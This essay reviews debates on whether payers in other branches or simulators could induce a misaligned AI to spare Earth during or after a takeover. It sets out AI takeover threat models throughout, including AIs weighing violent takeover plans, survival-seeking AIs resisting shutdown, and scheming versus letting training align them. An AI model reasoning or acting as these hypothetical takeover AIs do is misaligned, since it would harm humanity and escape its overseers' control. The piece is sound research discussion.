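An AI whose goals concern only its own universe gains nothing from ten planets in another branch, however much measure that branch has. It could still respond to a payer in its own universe, or to the chance that it is in a simulation. If "its own universe" means the physical universe that contains it, a simulated copy would gain from ten real planets, and the AI should spare Earth if it puts the chance of being a copy above 1 in 11. If it cares only about the world it can see, planets outside the simulation don't count, and the simulators would have to add ten planets to the simulated sky. The number of simulations also matters to this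 AI, since more copies raise the chance that it is one of them.

Some goals depend on how many universes contain a thing, and hardly at all on how much of it there is. *Universes can specialize* mentions agents that want a whole small universe used in a particular way, and others that want a small structure in many universes. A payer could satisfy an AI of the second kind by building, say, a single gold obelisk, but so could anyone else in her branch. In the essay's example, someone badly wants a certain QR code placed somewhere in your universe. You can't charge much for it, because competition from your neighbours would drive the price down to the cost of making it. Similarly, humans who ask for Earth's survival in return for one obelisk could be undercut by someone who asks for less.

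An AI that discounts the future, valuing things less the later they arrive, is also hard to compensate. Suppose a planet loses 5 percent of its value to the AI for every year the AI has to wait, and the payer's branch has the same measure as the AI's. Ten planets that become paperclips a century after the takeover are then worth about 0.06 of a planet at the time of the takeover, so the payer would have to offer about 170 to match one planet. If she needs a thousand years, she would have to offer about 2 × 10^22. Simulators have an advantage because they can hand over the planets as soon as the AI passes the test.

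A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* raised the possibility of discounting and said it was unclear how it would work across simulations and the multiverse. Dates can be compared between branches that split recently, but an unrelated universe with its own laws of physics may have no year that corresponds to ours.

### Survival, reward and finished tasks

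Matolcsi thinks humans could get a better bargain from an AI that cares only about surviving, protecting its reward signal, or completing a hard but finite task. Such an AI has little use for one more planet once it controls everything else, and it very much wants not to be switched off.

Suppose that leaving Earth alone lowers a real AI's chance of surviving forever by one in a billion. Matolcsi would give a simulated AI a 50 percent chance of survival if it spares Earth and at most 25 percent otherwise, so the AI should spare Earth if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is more than about 1 in 250 million. For a paperclip maximizer that cares only about its own universe, that chance needs to be 1 in 11.

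This offer applies only to an AI that might be simulated. Survivors in another branch could build a copy of the AI and keep it running forever, but the original may not count that as its own survival. If the AI wants a high number in its own memory, raising the number in the copy's memory doesn't help. An AI that wants a high score on its current task has even less reason to care, since no payment in another branch would change that score.

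Such an AI could make its survival certain through an aligned successor, which may include a guardrail that protects the old AI and leaves it enough room to finish its task. Matolcsi adds a rule to avoid rewarding only AIs that seize power. If a capable AI in a simulation chooses not to scheme and lets its training align it, the simulators save a copy from before its values changed. They later revive the copy and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then handed power back.

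He admits that a survival-seeking AI might prefer to keep the universe and let simulated copies of its younger self live forever. He thinks it would still spare humans on Earth, because this takes few resources and improves its chances of survival if humans are running the simulation. Others could also offer it survival on their own terms, and humans would have to compete with them.

Finite tasks differ in whether they can be done elsewhere. The rogue AI in Nelson's 2007 message wanted a quantity C computed to 400 decimal places. If it doesn't mind who computes C or where, a payer could do it, but a reality large enough to contain payers probably also contains somebody who has already computed C. The AI would then have what it wants whether or not it spares anyone, so the payer would have nothing to offer. If it wants C computed in its own world, only a simulator or someone in its own universe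 can help.

### Goals that a payer can't or won't serve

An AI might want something from the particular humans on Earth, such as to rule them or to keep them in conditions it considers ideal. A payer in another branch can't supply those humans. Simulators can, but Matolcsi wouldn't let the AI take away the humans' freedom. He would also prefer to fill the simulations with actors from outside or with philosophical zombies, which behave like people but have no experiences. An AI that cared about real humans might lose interest once it learned this. He agreed in the comments that an AI with a special purpose for Earth itself would be a difficult case, but expected such AIs to be relatively rare.

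He worries more about goals that a payer would find abhorrent. An AI trained on human data could acquire strong and possibly horrible preferences about what should happen to humans or other sentient beings. He would accept an AI filling space with rats on heroin, which he neither values much nor minds. If the AI wanted something he couldn't allow, he would negotiate for a substitute that it considers as good as having its way on ten planets. For example, an AI that loves fox hunting could get thirty planets on which to hunt robot foxes that feel nothing.

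If an AI plans to fill the universe with something terrible, the payers might want a larger bargain and could offer it a lot to give up the worst part of its plan. Matolcsi thinks some AIs may refuse any compromise, and such an AI would have no reason to spare Earth.

If a payer refuses on ethical grounds to simulate some kinds of AI, an AI of that kind can also infer that it is in the real world. Matolcsi insists that everyone he creates should end up glad to exist. He imagines an AI that is more miserable the less of the universe is paperclips, but that refuses to be switched off because it still wants to make them. It could reason that decent simulators would never have created it, conclude that its world is real, and kill everyone. He would rather accept this risk than create such a being, and thinks it unlikely that anyone will build one by accident. He also thinks the simulators can't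 rule out creating sentient AIs, because a sentient AI would then know that it was in the real world.

### Paperclips or gold obelisks

Even if the AI would accept payment in another branch, the payer has to know what to make. Soares objected that the AIs in the failed branches would have different goals. In his example, perhaps 1 percent of branches survive, 1 percent have an AI that makes paperclips, 1 percent have one that makes giant gold obelisks, and so on. The survivors would struggle to work out which AI killed their counterparts, and they would have many kinds of AI to compensate.

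Matolcsi replied that this problem doesn't arise with simulations. The simulators have direct access to the AI, so they can give it planets and let it decide what to do with them. In a trade between branches, nobody can give the AI anything, so the payer has to serve its goal herself.

A commenter illustrated the difficulty by supposing that it takes 100 bits to describe what a misaligned AI wants, which allows 2^100 possible goals, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A civilization that devoted ten planets to each goal would need about 1.3 × 10^31 planets. The ordinary matter in the observable universe would make fewer than 10^29 Earths, so the civilization could serve fewer than one goal in a hundred. If it instead divided ten planets equally among them all, each goal would receive about a twentieth of a gram of matter, less than a paperclip weighs.

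Matolcsi answered that different branches can serve different goals. The survivors can spin "a big quantum wheel" and devote all ten planets to whichever goal comes up. If all 2^100 goals are equally likely, each comes up in 2^-100 of the successful branches and is the AI's goal in 2^-100 of the failed ones.

In the earlier case, human success has a measure of 0.2 and failure 0.8. AIs that want gold obelisks have a measure of 0.8 × 2^-100, so sparing Earth loses them that many planets. Payers draw gold obelisks in branches with a measure of 0.2 × 2^-100 and make ten planets' worth, for a total of 2 × 2^-100. The factor of 2^-100 cancels, leaving 2 against 0.8, the same as if every AI had wanted paperclips. Each payer also has to predict only the kind of AI whose goal she drew, and check that it would have spared its humans.

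The goals needn't be equally likely, as long as payers draw each about as often as it occurs. Say that a share *f* of the failed branches have an AI with a certain goal, and that payers serve that goal in a share *q* of the successful ones. The AI accepts when

10 × 0.2 × *q* > 0.8 × *f*

or when *q* is more than 0.4 times *f*. The payers can therefore underestimate how common a goal is by a factor of up to two and a half before AIs with that goal start to refuse. Matolcsi thought accurate sampling would be easy for a mature civilization, which could simulate how people come to build misaligned AIs and see what the AIs want.

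Another commenter defended the idea by analogy with resurrection. Someone who tries to bring back a dead friend by generating a random file will almost certainly produce a stranger. But if people in other branches do the same, one of them will produce the friend, and the stranger will be someone whom others wanted back. Likewise, a wrong guess about one AI would be a correct guess about another. The argument assumes that every stranger really lived somewhere, and Soares disputed the corresponding assumption that every guessed AI really exists somewhere.

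### Plausible worlds and actual ones

Soares objects that payers can only sample from civilizations that look plausible to them, which far outnumber those that physics actually produces in any quantity. He compared the actual ones to thin, wiggly curves etched across a disk. It is easy to pick a random point on the disk and draw a plausible curve through it, but much harder to pick only points that lie on the real curves.

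He also used the example of a gas that starts out compressed in one corner of a box and spreads out. Billions of years later, someone can measure its pressure and temperature and easily describe arrangements of particles that fit, but almost none of these would return to the corner if time ran backwards. To find the ones that would, you would have to know the starting state and follow every particle from there. Similarly, a civilization trying to work out which other civilizations died would have to know the state of the universe at the Big Bang and work forward from it.

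Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. An even spread over 2^*n* possibilities has *n* bits of entropy. If the payers' distribution has 50 more bits than the one physics produces, only one payment in 2^50 goes toward an AI that exists in any quantity, and *q* in the inequality above shrinks to about *f* × 2^-50. Each extra bit halves what the payers can buy, as each extra coin flip did in Soares's estimate of how rarely humans survive.

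The rarity of surviving branches and the leftover bits each multiply the price. If one in a billion of the branches descended from our distant ancestors survives, 50 leftover bits raise the price of each spared star from about a billion stars to about 1.2 × 10^24, roughly thirty times what the survivors own. They can still pay if the AI gives up only Earth's matter and not a whole star. With 1,000 leftover bits, they can't buy anything. Soares thought 50 was very generous to the payers and 1,000 a reasonable guess, even for a mature superintelligence.

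The figure of 1,000 matters most to a payer who wants to save one particular civilization. A payer willing to help whichever people a gold-obelisk AI has captured only has to guess the AI's goal. If 100 bits can describe any goal, a payer who guesses at random falls short by at most 100 bits. That would still be far too many, but survivors who know something about how people build AIs should do much better than random.

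Waiting to learn more wouldn't help either. Soares observed that by the time humans have exactly the right AI code to simulate, the AI is nearly finished and most of them are about to die. Survivors in histories that split off earlier have more resources but don't know which AI to simulate.

### How likely the AI should think a simulation is

Matolcsi asked how the objection was supposed to apply to simulations, where all that matters is that the AI can't tell whether it is in one. He imagined God telling two AIs that no others exist and that one of them is in a simulation. The simulated AI gets ten planets in the real world if it gives one up, while the real AI gets nothing for doing so. One AI wants paperclips, the other wants corkscrews, and their worlds look quite different. Matolcsi expected both to give up a planet, even though the simulators never copied the real AI or learned what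 it wanted.

Soares thought God's announcement made the problem too easy. Without it, each AI has to estimate the chance that the world it sees is simulated. Suppose the simulators choose evenly among 2^*N* plausible worlds. If the AI gives probability *p* to being in an ordinary physical branch, it should give only about *p* × 2^-*N* to being in a simulation of this world. To make up for this, the simulators would have to run something like 2^*N* simulations, and they can't give ten planets to that many AIs.

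Matolcsi replied that the AI is no better than the simulators at working out which worlds physics produces. The strength of gravity on its planet and the name of the person who built it are as surprising in a real world as in a simulated one, so they shouldn't change its estimate of the chance that it is in a simulation. If it knows only that evolved life succeeds in half of all branches and that each success runs two simulations, it should put that chance at two in three, whatever else it notices.

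A commenter called dxu thought an ideal reasoner would disagree. Such a reasoner considers every computer program that could have generated its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. A program that generates the history of the universe and picks out a branch is shorter than one that must also find a particular simulation inside that branch. Matolcsi answered that finding a server on a distant planet should take no more instructions than finding Earth. Soares agreed with dxu, because the program must specify which of the 2^*N* possible simulations is running on the server.

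Soares also asked why an AI is justified in assuming that its world has an orderly past, since an AI that never existed would reason the same way and be wrong. He answered that no such AIs exist to make the mistake. He called this an inelegant hack and said that nobody yet has a good theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should reason about such things.

### What Soares withdrew

Matolcsi offered Soares a $100 bet, to be decided by judges they both trusted. Matolcsi changed Soares's mind while they were discussing the terms in private, so they never completed the bet. Soares then wrote that his claim about leftover entropy had been wrong.

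He conceded first that the simulators' uncertainty doesn't make the simulations less real. They may choose a civilization that never evolved anywhere, but they run it in a branch with plenty of measure, so the AI inside it exists as much as any other. They could also avoid guessing if a species in their own territory is about to launch a misaligned AI, because they can use that AI as their sample.

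His second, more general concession was that AIs should accept the trade even if the payers' distribution has far too much entropy, provided that the simulations are convincing and an AI's goals don't reveal whether it is simulated. Suppose each successful branch simulates one AI and each failed branch contains one real AI, with the same measures of 0.2 and 0.8. Hardly any simulated AI wants what a real one wants, but an AI that can't tell which it is has a 20 percent chance of being simulated. If it spares Earth, it gains 0.2 × 10 = 2 planets in expectation and gives up 0.8. AIs as a group end up controlling more of reality, and so does each one in expectation.

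This reply requires more of the AI than the quantum wheel does. With the wheel, a paperclip AI that knows it is real still gains, because somebody elsewhere is making paperclips. If the leftover entropy is large, almost nobody is making them, so the AI gains only if it doesn't know it is real, or if it follows the policy it would have chosen before it found out.

Soares still endorsed the rest of his argument. He thinks simulators who wait for a nearby species to fail don't need to hide from its AI, because they could openly buy the captured people from it. The scheme would then amount to a sale to local aliens. Matolcsi agreed that buying doomed aliens was worthwhile, but he also wanted to simulate invented civilizations. Those simulations would give a misaligned AI a reason to spare humans even if it eventually found no friendly aliens within reach.

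Another commenter thought Soares had conceded too much. The commenter argued that if simulators choose among far more possible worlds than physics produces, most of those worlds are never simulated. An ideal reasoner could examine its own world, work out that no simulator had built it, and correctly conclude that its world is real. It should also expect a simulated world to differ noticeably from a physical one. The commenter admitted that this assumes a reasoner who can tell a very good simulation from a perfect one, which no limited mind can do, and invited Soares or Matolcsi to explain what was wrong with the argument.

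Soares accepted much of this, including that entropy makes it hard even for a superintelligence to convince another superintelligence that it might be in a simulation. If the simulators can't convince it, they can buy far less, except from AIs that arise among nearby aliens. They could intercept the AI's attempts to check its own reasoning, but he thought this would strain the trade and come close to being a threat.

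The withdrawn objection therefore still counts against a trade with a mature AI. It counts less against Matolcsi's plan, which requires a young AI to commit itself before it can make these calculations.

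## What survival would cost and what payers could offer

An AI that believes distant payers exist and can give it what it wants still has to compare their offer with what it would lose by sparing Earth. An offer of ten planets in exchange for Earth may not be enough, because the planet itself is only a tiny part of the loss. Sparing it may also delay the AI's expansion into space, and it leaves people alive who might interfere.

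### The condition for a deal

Let the payers' branches have a total measure of *w*, and suppose the payers spend a share *f* of everything they own on saving humans elsewhere. Let the misaligned AIs' branches have a total measure of *m*, and suppose each AI gives up a share *c* of its universe by sparing its humans. If all the universes are the same size, the payments add up to *w* × *f* and the losses to *m* × *c*. AIs with linear returns therefore gain when

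*wf* / *m* > *c*

The left side is the offer, the share of a universe that each AI receives on average. As in the simpler case of one payer and one AI, the offer is worth less to an AI if sparing humanity only partly determines whether it receives a share.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares agreed that if humans survive in 1/X of reality and spend 1/Y of their universe, they are offering the AI 1/(X × Y) of a universe. He accepts that this gives them something to bargain with if it is more than the AI loses by preserving them.

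Greenblatt suggested what he considered conservative figures, in which evolved life controls about 1 percent of the total measure and spends a millionth of its resources on saving aliens from being killed. If misaligned AIs hold the other 99 percent, the offer is about one part in 100 million of a universe. His less cautious guess was that evolved life controls half of all resources, which would raise the offer to a millionth. Soares didn't object to 1 percent for evolved life in general, but he doubted that humanity survives in anything like 1 percent of the branches that have split from ours over the last 12,000 years.

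### What a year of delay costs

Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that something leaving Earth now at the speed of light could reach about 20 billion galaxies, containing between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Their average mass is half the Sun's. If there are 10^22 of them, Earth's mass is about 6 × 10^-28 of their total mass, and an offer of 10^-8 of that total is more than 10^19 times Earth's mass.

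Matolcsi pointed out that the AI's main loss from keeping Earth habitable may be a delay in launching its space probes. The fastest way to expand could be to turn the whole planet into probe factories, which would probably make it uninhabitable.

Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a late start puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. According to Ord, the region we can still affect is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is 3 divided by 16.5 billion. This is close to Ord's rounded figure of one part in 5 billion (2 × 10^-10), or about three galaxies a year. The fraction is nearly the same for any spacecraft that travels at more than 2 percent of the speed of light.

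At this rate, giving up Earth's matter loses the AI as much as a delay of about a ten-billionth of a second. Giving up the Sun as well loses it as much as a delay of less than a ten-thousandth of a second. A year's delay loses it as much as giving up about 3 × 10^17 Earths, so an offer of ten planets would be far too small to make up for one, while an offer of 10^-8 would be fifty times what is needed.

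The margin disappears if the AI has rivals. Matolcsi noted that alien civilizations might be expanding towards us and would then take some of the territory that a late-starting AI missed. He put the nearest ones at least 100 million light years away, since if they were more common, one would already have conquered Earth. He concluded that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of what it could reach. The AI would then have no reason to accept the offer, because it would only equal the loss.

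Matolcsi's limit is approximate. Suppose rivals 100 million light years away on every side set out at the earliest time the AI could have, and travel at the same speed. Without a delay, the AI's territory would extend about 50 million light years in each direction. A year's delay would move its edge inwards by half a light year, so the AI would lose about 3 × 10^-8 of its territory, three times Matolcsi's figure. If some rivals are farther away, the loss is smaller.

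If evolved life holds only 0.1 percent of the measure, a figure Greenblatt also considered, payers who spend a millionth of their resources can offer 10^-9. That is five times what an AI without rivals would lose from a year's delay, but only a tenth of Matolcsi's limit of 10^-8. To reach that limit, the payers would have to spend about 10^-5 of their resources. A commenter who agreed with most of Matolcsi's post thought payers should spend between a billionth and a ten-millionth of their resources.

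### Whether the AI would be in a hurry

Ord concludes that a civilization like ours has little reason to rush. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of surviving until launch by one part in 5 billion, or improves what the civilization does in each galaxy by the same proportion. Waiting even a million years would lose only about 0.02 percent of the galaxies.

Matolcsi thinks an AI would be wise to make sure its successors share its goals, and to think through questions about simulations and trade, before it launches probes it might lose control of. If this takes years anyway, the AI could leave Earth alone in the meantime and build its industry on Mars. Another commenter proposed moving everyone to a space station weighing a trillion tons, about 125 tons per person, while the AI dismantles Earth. The AI could give them a new planet a few thousand years later.

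Some AIs would lose far more from waiting, though. An AI that discounts the future by 5 percent a year would lose 5 percent of the value of its universe from a year's delay. Payers with 1 percent of the measure couldn't make up for that even with everything they own, because their wealth comes to only about 1 percent of a universe for each AI.

Ord's figure also assumes that the expansion of space will keep accelerating. He calls this the most widely accepted model but says it isn't settled. If the acceleration stopped, galaxies would not become unreachable in this way, and delay would matter mainly because of rivals.

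### Danger during the takeover

By the same arithmetic, even a small risk to the AI can matter as much as a long delay. If sparing humans raises its chance of losing everything by one in 5 billion, the expected loss equals that of a year's delay. If it raises the chance by one in a million, the expected loss equals that of a 5,000-year delay.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought much of the loss would come from this. He accepted that an AI whose victory was guaranteed might not give up much by leaving humans alive, although he thought even that sacrifice would not be worthwhile. Before then, every additional year on Earth leaves time for someone to build a hostile AI or for an asteroid to hit. He also thought that an AI unable to turn its starting planet into an ideal base would lose a non-trivial fraction of the future. He could imagine it quickly scanning people's brains and reviving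 them a few years later, but he would be surprised if it let the people alive today go on living.

Matolcsi replied that he would be surprised if keeping humanity alive delayed the AI by more than a year. He agreed that the takeover itself could be very violent, but didn't see why hunting down everyone in Argentina would be an important step in it.

The two disagree mostly about the size of *c*. The table shows what share of their resources payers would have to spend to match various losses, assuming misaligned AIs hold all the remaining measure.

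| What the AI loses by sparing humans | Share of its universe | Payers hold 1% | Payers hold 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's matter | 6 × 10^-28 | 6 × 10^-26 | 6 × 10^-25 |
| One year, no rivals | 2 × 10^-10 | 2 × 10^-8 | 2 × 10^-7 |
| One year, rivals nearby (Matolcsi's limit) | 10^-8 | 10^-6 | 10^-5 |
| Extra one-in-a-million chance of defeat | 10^-6 | 10^-4 | 10^-3 |
| Extra one-in-a-thousand chance of defeat | 10^-3 | 10% | nearly everything |

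Payers could afford any of the first three rows, but the last would take at least a tenth of their wealth.

Suppose an AI has two plans for taking over. The first kills hundreds of millions of people and works 90 percent of the time, while the second kills almost nobody and works 89 percent of the time. The AI would prefer the second only if it received more than 1.1 percent of a universe whenever it succeeded. Payers with 1 percent of the measure couldn't offer that much even if they gave up everything they had. Once the AI is in control and can watch every laboratory on Earth, letting the survivors live might add almost no danger, and a hundred-millionth of a universe could be more than enough to persuade it.

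The commenter who suggested payments of up to a ten-millionth made the same distinction. Changing what an AI does after it has nearly complete control might take about that much, but changing its takeover plan would take far more, especially if several AIs were racing each other. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly predicts that large fractions of people would die but that literal extinction is unlikely. It describes itself as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

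### A share in proportion to the odds

One of Matolcsi's critics argued from bargaining theory. Alice and Bob both want a pie, and both know that Alice would win a fight over it with probability 1 − *p*. If they settle instead, Bob gets a share of roughly *p* and Alice gets the rest. Humans who had a small chance *p* of beating the AI are in Bob's position, and the critic doubted that running simulations could get them more than Bob's share. He saw no reason why that share should secure a billion years of survival, when it might secure only a year or an hour.

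Greenblatt answered that the share only has to be large enough, and that a hundred-millionth of expected resources should suffice. The deal condition gives the same answer. If the payers spent everything they had (*f* = 1), they could match a loss of 10^-8 with a measure of only about 10^-8. Someone with a 1 percent chance of winning is entitled to about a million times that. Matolcsi agreed that humanity's share is proportional to its chance of success, and he wanted to trade a slice of it to save the people in the other branches.

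Payers would also need to offer only slightly more to have humanity spared for a billion years than for one year. The AI loses most at the start, when it slows its expansion or runs an extra risk. After that, it gives up only a planet and some sunlight, however long people live there.

### Who would pay

For a total utilitarian, the trade is much worse than ten planets for one. If each AI must be compensated for a year's delay, the payers give up about 3 × 10^17 Earths' worth of matter for every Earth they save, after adjusting for measure. Even a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe is about 200 galaxies.

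Soares guessed that the trade wouldn't be worthwhile even if nothing were lost in the exchange. He thought one big universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones, just as two people can have more fun in one room than in separate rooms. Someone with these values has increasing returns to resources and wouldn't give up one planet to save another.

Matolcsi replied that people who disagreed could spend their own resources. He calculated that if currently living people divided the universe equally, the shares of 80 of them would cover a hundred-millionth of it. This assumes that successful and failed branches have equal measure. If successful branches hold 1 percent of the measure, covering the same loss takes the shares of about 8,000 people, and at 0.1 percent it takes about 80,000. Some people would make these payments unless everyone came to share one view or dissenters weren't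 allowed to act on theirs, a future Matolcsi didn't think sounded very glorious.

He also objected to people warning parents that AI will probably kill their children while refusing to commit a billionth of humanity's future resources to preventing it. He thought they should admit that they care mostly about the cosmic future.

The people who will control those resources may be less generous than people are now. One commenter observed that our returns to money diminish roughly logarithmically, partly because we run out of good opportunities to use it. With such returns, someone who gives up a hundred-millionth of her wealth hardly notices. Future utilitarians who turn resources directly into what they value would not run out of opportunities, so the same fraction would matter much more to them.

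Matolcsi's own preferences may not be consistent either. Another commenter considered what someone willing to pay for each lost Earth might want. If she wants at least one Earth to continue, she already has that wherever humans succeeded. If she wants as many Earths as possible, she should create new ones, and has no reason to stop at one for each misaligned AI. The commenter suspected that people feel deeply that only one copy of them exists, even when they accept a theory that implies otherwise.

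Habryka was similarly unsure whether he should prefer saving humanity in another universe to recreating Earth as a reserve in his own, which seemed much easier. A third commenter suggested asking the AI only to make people's deaths painless and instant, after which the payers could simulate the same people themselves.

Matolcsi conceded that the objection about consistency was probably right, and said such arguments had made him more sympathetic to total utilitarianism over the previous year. But he compares his moral views to a parliament in which the factions favoring Earth's survival in the ordinary way still hold far more than one seat in a hundred million. He expects every moral theory to turn out somewhat incoherent.

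Only a minority of potential payers would have to be persuaded by the argument, as long as *c* stays near the cost of a year's delay. At *w* = 1 percent, it would be enough if one person in a thousand spent a thousandth of her share. Insurance among civilizations would add payers who have a selfish reason to take part.

### What trade adds

Habryka's main objection was that trade does not increase humanity's share of the multiverse. Trade can move resources from branches where humans succeed to branches where they fail, but the AIs would probably take some of them.

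Suppose humans succeed in branches with a measure of 0.2, and misaligned AIs hold the other 0.8. To get 1 percent of each universe they lost, humans must give up at least 4 percent of each universe they won. Both amounts come to 0.8 percent of the total, so humans still end up with 20 percent.

Suppose instead that they want only Earth, and that sparing it takes a hundred-millionth of each AI's universe. A deal then raises the share of the measure in which humans survive from 20 percent to 100 percent, and lowers their share of resources from 20 percent to about 19.9999992 percent. This is a fivefold improvement for someone who counts branches where people live, but almost no change for someone who counts resources.

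If humans had succeeded nowhere, they would have nothing to offer and the trade would save nobody. Habryka therefore called trade a potential multiplier on success that leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. In his view, people who care about the long-term future should still try to control as much of it as possible, and could bargain with that control later. He didn't see how such arguments could change what anyone should do now.

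One reply was that even if every species like humans fails at alignment, more competent aliens might succeed and trade for our survival. Habryka disagreed, though he said he hadn't thought about it very hard.

Matolcsi agreed that gaining control of the future was the priority, but disagreed that trade made no difference to whether an AI would kill everyone. Another commenter argued that, under common-sense morality, people should be somewhat less worried about AI takeover because there is a reasonable chance that an AI would have these reasons not to kill many people in the most straightforward sense.

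Habryka thought this missed the scale of the loss. He said a few billion deaths are equivalent to a few decades of population growth, whereas a takeover would destroy humanity's whole future, which is vastly worse under almost everyone's ethics. The other commenter agreed that any description of the danger should include losing control of the future. But he tentatively doubted that most people would find it extremely bad if humans eventually kept Earth and the solar system while an AI took everything else. He thought payers could secure that outcome fairly easily, since they would mostly have to compensate the AI for killing fewer people on its way to power and for starting its expansion late.

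## Rival bids, and what the winning bid would buy

An offer that more than makes up for an AI's losses can still fail if someone else offers more. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares gives competing offers as one of his main reasons for doubting the trade. He imagines a staple-making AI in another branch where humans lost, which will turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip AI turns its last planet into staples. He adds that the staple maker's branch might have more measure than the one where humans succeeded.

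If both AIs have linear returns, they can't both gain from this exchange. The staple maker gains only if the paperclip AI's branch has more than twice the measure of its own, and the paperclip AI gains only if that branch has less than twice the measure. A rival of this kind must have diminishing returns, or a universe better suited to making paperclips than staples. Matolcsi grants that AIs with linear returns can gain from some trades, such as making objects that work as both paperclips and corkscrews, but he doesn't think this affects the bargain over Earth.

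The staple maker also has no reason to want Earth in particular, so the paperclip AI can give it another planet and still accept the humans' offer. Rivals make sparing Earth a bigger loss for the AI only if they will buy as much matter as it wants to sell, because every planet left to humans is then one it could have sold. Suppose they offer the equivalent of 1.5 planets for each one, after adjusting for measure. In the earlier case, where success has a measure of 0.2, the humans' ten planets are worth 2 to the AI, and sparing Earth now loses it 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The AI would still accept the humans' offer unless the staple makers offered more than 2.5 planets for each one.

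Faville thinks a deal with humans would hardly compete with an AI's other trades, because the AI could spend its profit from the deal on whatever else it wants to buy. He names exceptions, such as a rival opportunity that takes everything the AI has, or one that is worth more the earlier the AI starts on it. Searching for partners like us might also take more resources than the trade brings in.

### Bids from an AI's older self

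After it has won, the AI could also bid against humans by simulating its younger self. The commenter who suggested this pointed out that the AI may need fewer simulations than the humans run, because the branches where it wins have more measure than the branches where humans win.

A rival AI would also have to match the humans' rewards. Suppose humans succeed in branches with a measure of 0.01, run a million simulations in each, and give ten planets to every copy that spares Earth. Weighted by measure, the rewards come to 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 100,000 planets. To match that, an AI that won in the other 99 percent of the measure would have to give about 100,000 planets to copies that took Earth, just to ensure that its younger self took one planet.

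If the AI doesn't care where its paperclips are, the prizes don't tempt the copies, because the older AI would have turned those planets into paperclips anyway and winning them adds nothing to the total. If each copy wants planets of its own, the prizes would tempt it, but the older AI loses 100,000 planets to gain one.

An AI that wants only to survive is different, because its older self can keep many copies running with very little matter. Greenblatt expects such AIs to attract bids from everyone who can run simulations. Competition would then push bidders to offer about as much for the AI's resources as those resources are worth. Humans might still get Earth, but they shouldn't expect the AI to give them the universe in return for a promise of survival, which Matolcsi had hoped for. Matolcsi thought such an AI might consider humans before other simulators, and so deal with them first,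 but he found this less likely after reading Greenblatt's comment.

He also admits he may be underestimating how many others have a reason to simulate Earth. An AI that could think of many possible simulators might give up trying to please any of them, or obey whichever seemed most likely.

### Descendants of crows and crocodiles

Other species on Earth might have built AI if evolution had gone differently. One commenter supposed that at the start of the Triassic, about 250 million years ago, the group of reptiles that includes crocodiles had a 20 percent chance of producing a civilization with an aligned AI. Perhaps 5 percent of the branches from that time produce humans, and 0.01 percent produce humans who align their AI.

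On these invented figures, the crocodiles' successors have 2,000 times the measure of ours. If the humans spend a millionth of their resources on Earth, the crocodiles can match them with one two-billionth of theirs. The commenter thought an AI that took humans seriously as trading partners should also ask what the most powerful coalition wanted, and should commit to finding out before it learned whether it was in a simulation. He granted that human successors are easier to model, because the AI has humans to study.

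Another commenter argued that if an AI should be kind to humans for the sake of their successors elsewhere, then humans should stop being cruel to crows now, for the sake of aligned AIs built by crows. The first reply was that humans can wait to consider what such an AI would want until they are ready to build simulations themselves. The commenter answered that people who think they can already make such bargains should start at once.

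Matolcsi agreed that people should treat animals well, but didn't think the cases were alike. He doubted that future humans would run simulations in which crows build an industrial civilization and earn rewards for their kindness to baboons. Humans care no more about baboons than about hippos, and he expected crows to feel the same about their less intelligent relatives. The humans who live through the arrival of powerful AI will remember fearing for their families, but no crow 50 million years ago feared that primates would win and wished for an arrangement to protect its relatives.

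Matolcsi claims that humanity will generally be hard to outbid for Earth, because few other bidders already have something here that they want to protect. He would give up a galaxy in worlds where humans win to keep Earth in worlds where they lose. His claim is strongest for bidders who treat planets as interchangeable. It is weaker for bidders with a special interest in humans, and his only answer to them is that he expects them to be rare.

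### Norms in place of bargains

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch thinks people pay too much attention to trades between two parties. He argues that a civilization does better by working out what many others would value and supplying that, since all of them may then reward it. He also sees civilizations as members of an "acausal society" who can agree on norms and refuse to trade with those who break them.

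Critch expects many of these norms to protect boundaries, such as a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard or the border of a country. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. For example, he says aliens should get our consent before they visit Earth. A norm like this would forbid an AI to take the planet from its inhabitants, whatever rivals offered for it.

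Critch also argues that the members needn't simulate each other. They can reason about each other's rules instead. Let *x* mean that every member respects the boundary, and let □ mean "it is provable that". Suppose each member complies if it can prove that a proof of everyone's compliance would be enough to bring that compliance about. Together their rules guarantee the third line below, and the rest follows by a result known as Payor's lemma:

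1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), which is true of any statement
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), from line 1
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, the members' rules
4. □*x* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because line 4 has just been proved
6. *x*, from lines 3 and 5

The lemma shows that members who adopt such rules will comply. It gives a paperclip maximizer no reason to adopt them.

The threat of being excluded from acausal trade might give a misaligned AI a stronger reason to spare Earth than payment would. In an exchange with Wei Dai about trade between universes, one participant guessed that the gains might amount to 10 percent of the value of our universe, though he was wildly uncertain. If so, an AI that lost even a small part of those gains for taking Earth would lose far more than the hundred-millionth of a universe that payers might offer it. But the traders who excluded it would lose their own gains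 from trading with it, and many of them may have taken their own makers' planets. One reader of Critch's essay observed that if civilizations like ours usually lose control of their AIs, most of the traders might be misaligned AIs.

The same reader asked why such a society would settle on norms when its members could merge their goals instead. If they weighted each goal by the resources behind it, concern for captured species would count for about as much as in ordinary trade, which is a hundred-millionth of the merged goal on Greenblatt's conservative figures. Another reader thought that the norms might reflect circumstances we know nothing about, and that most civilizations might, for example, hate logarithmic spirals. A third suspected that the norms would favour powerful members, because they would have less need to cooperate.

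Critch himself strongly suspects that AIs won't automatically discover and obey these norms, and he doesn't present them as a solution to AI safety.

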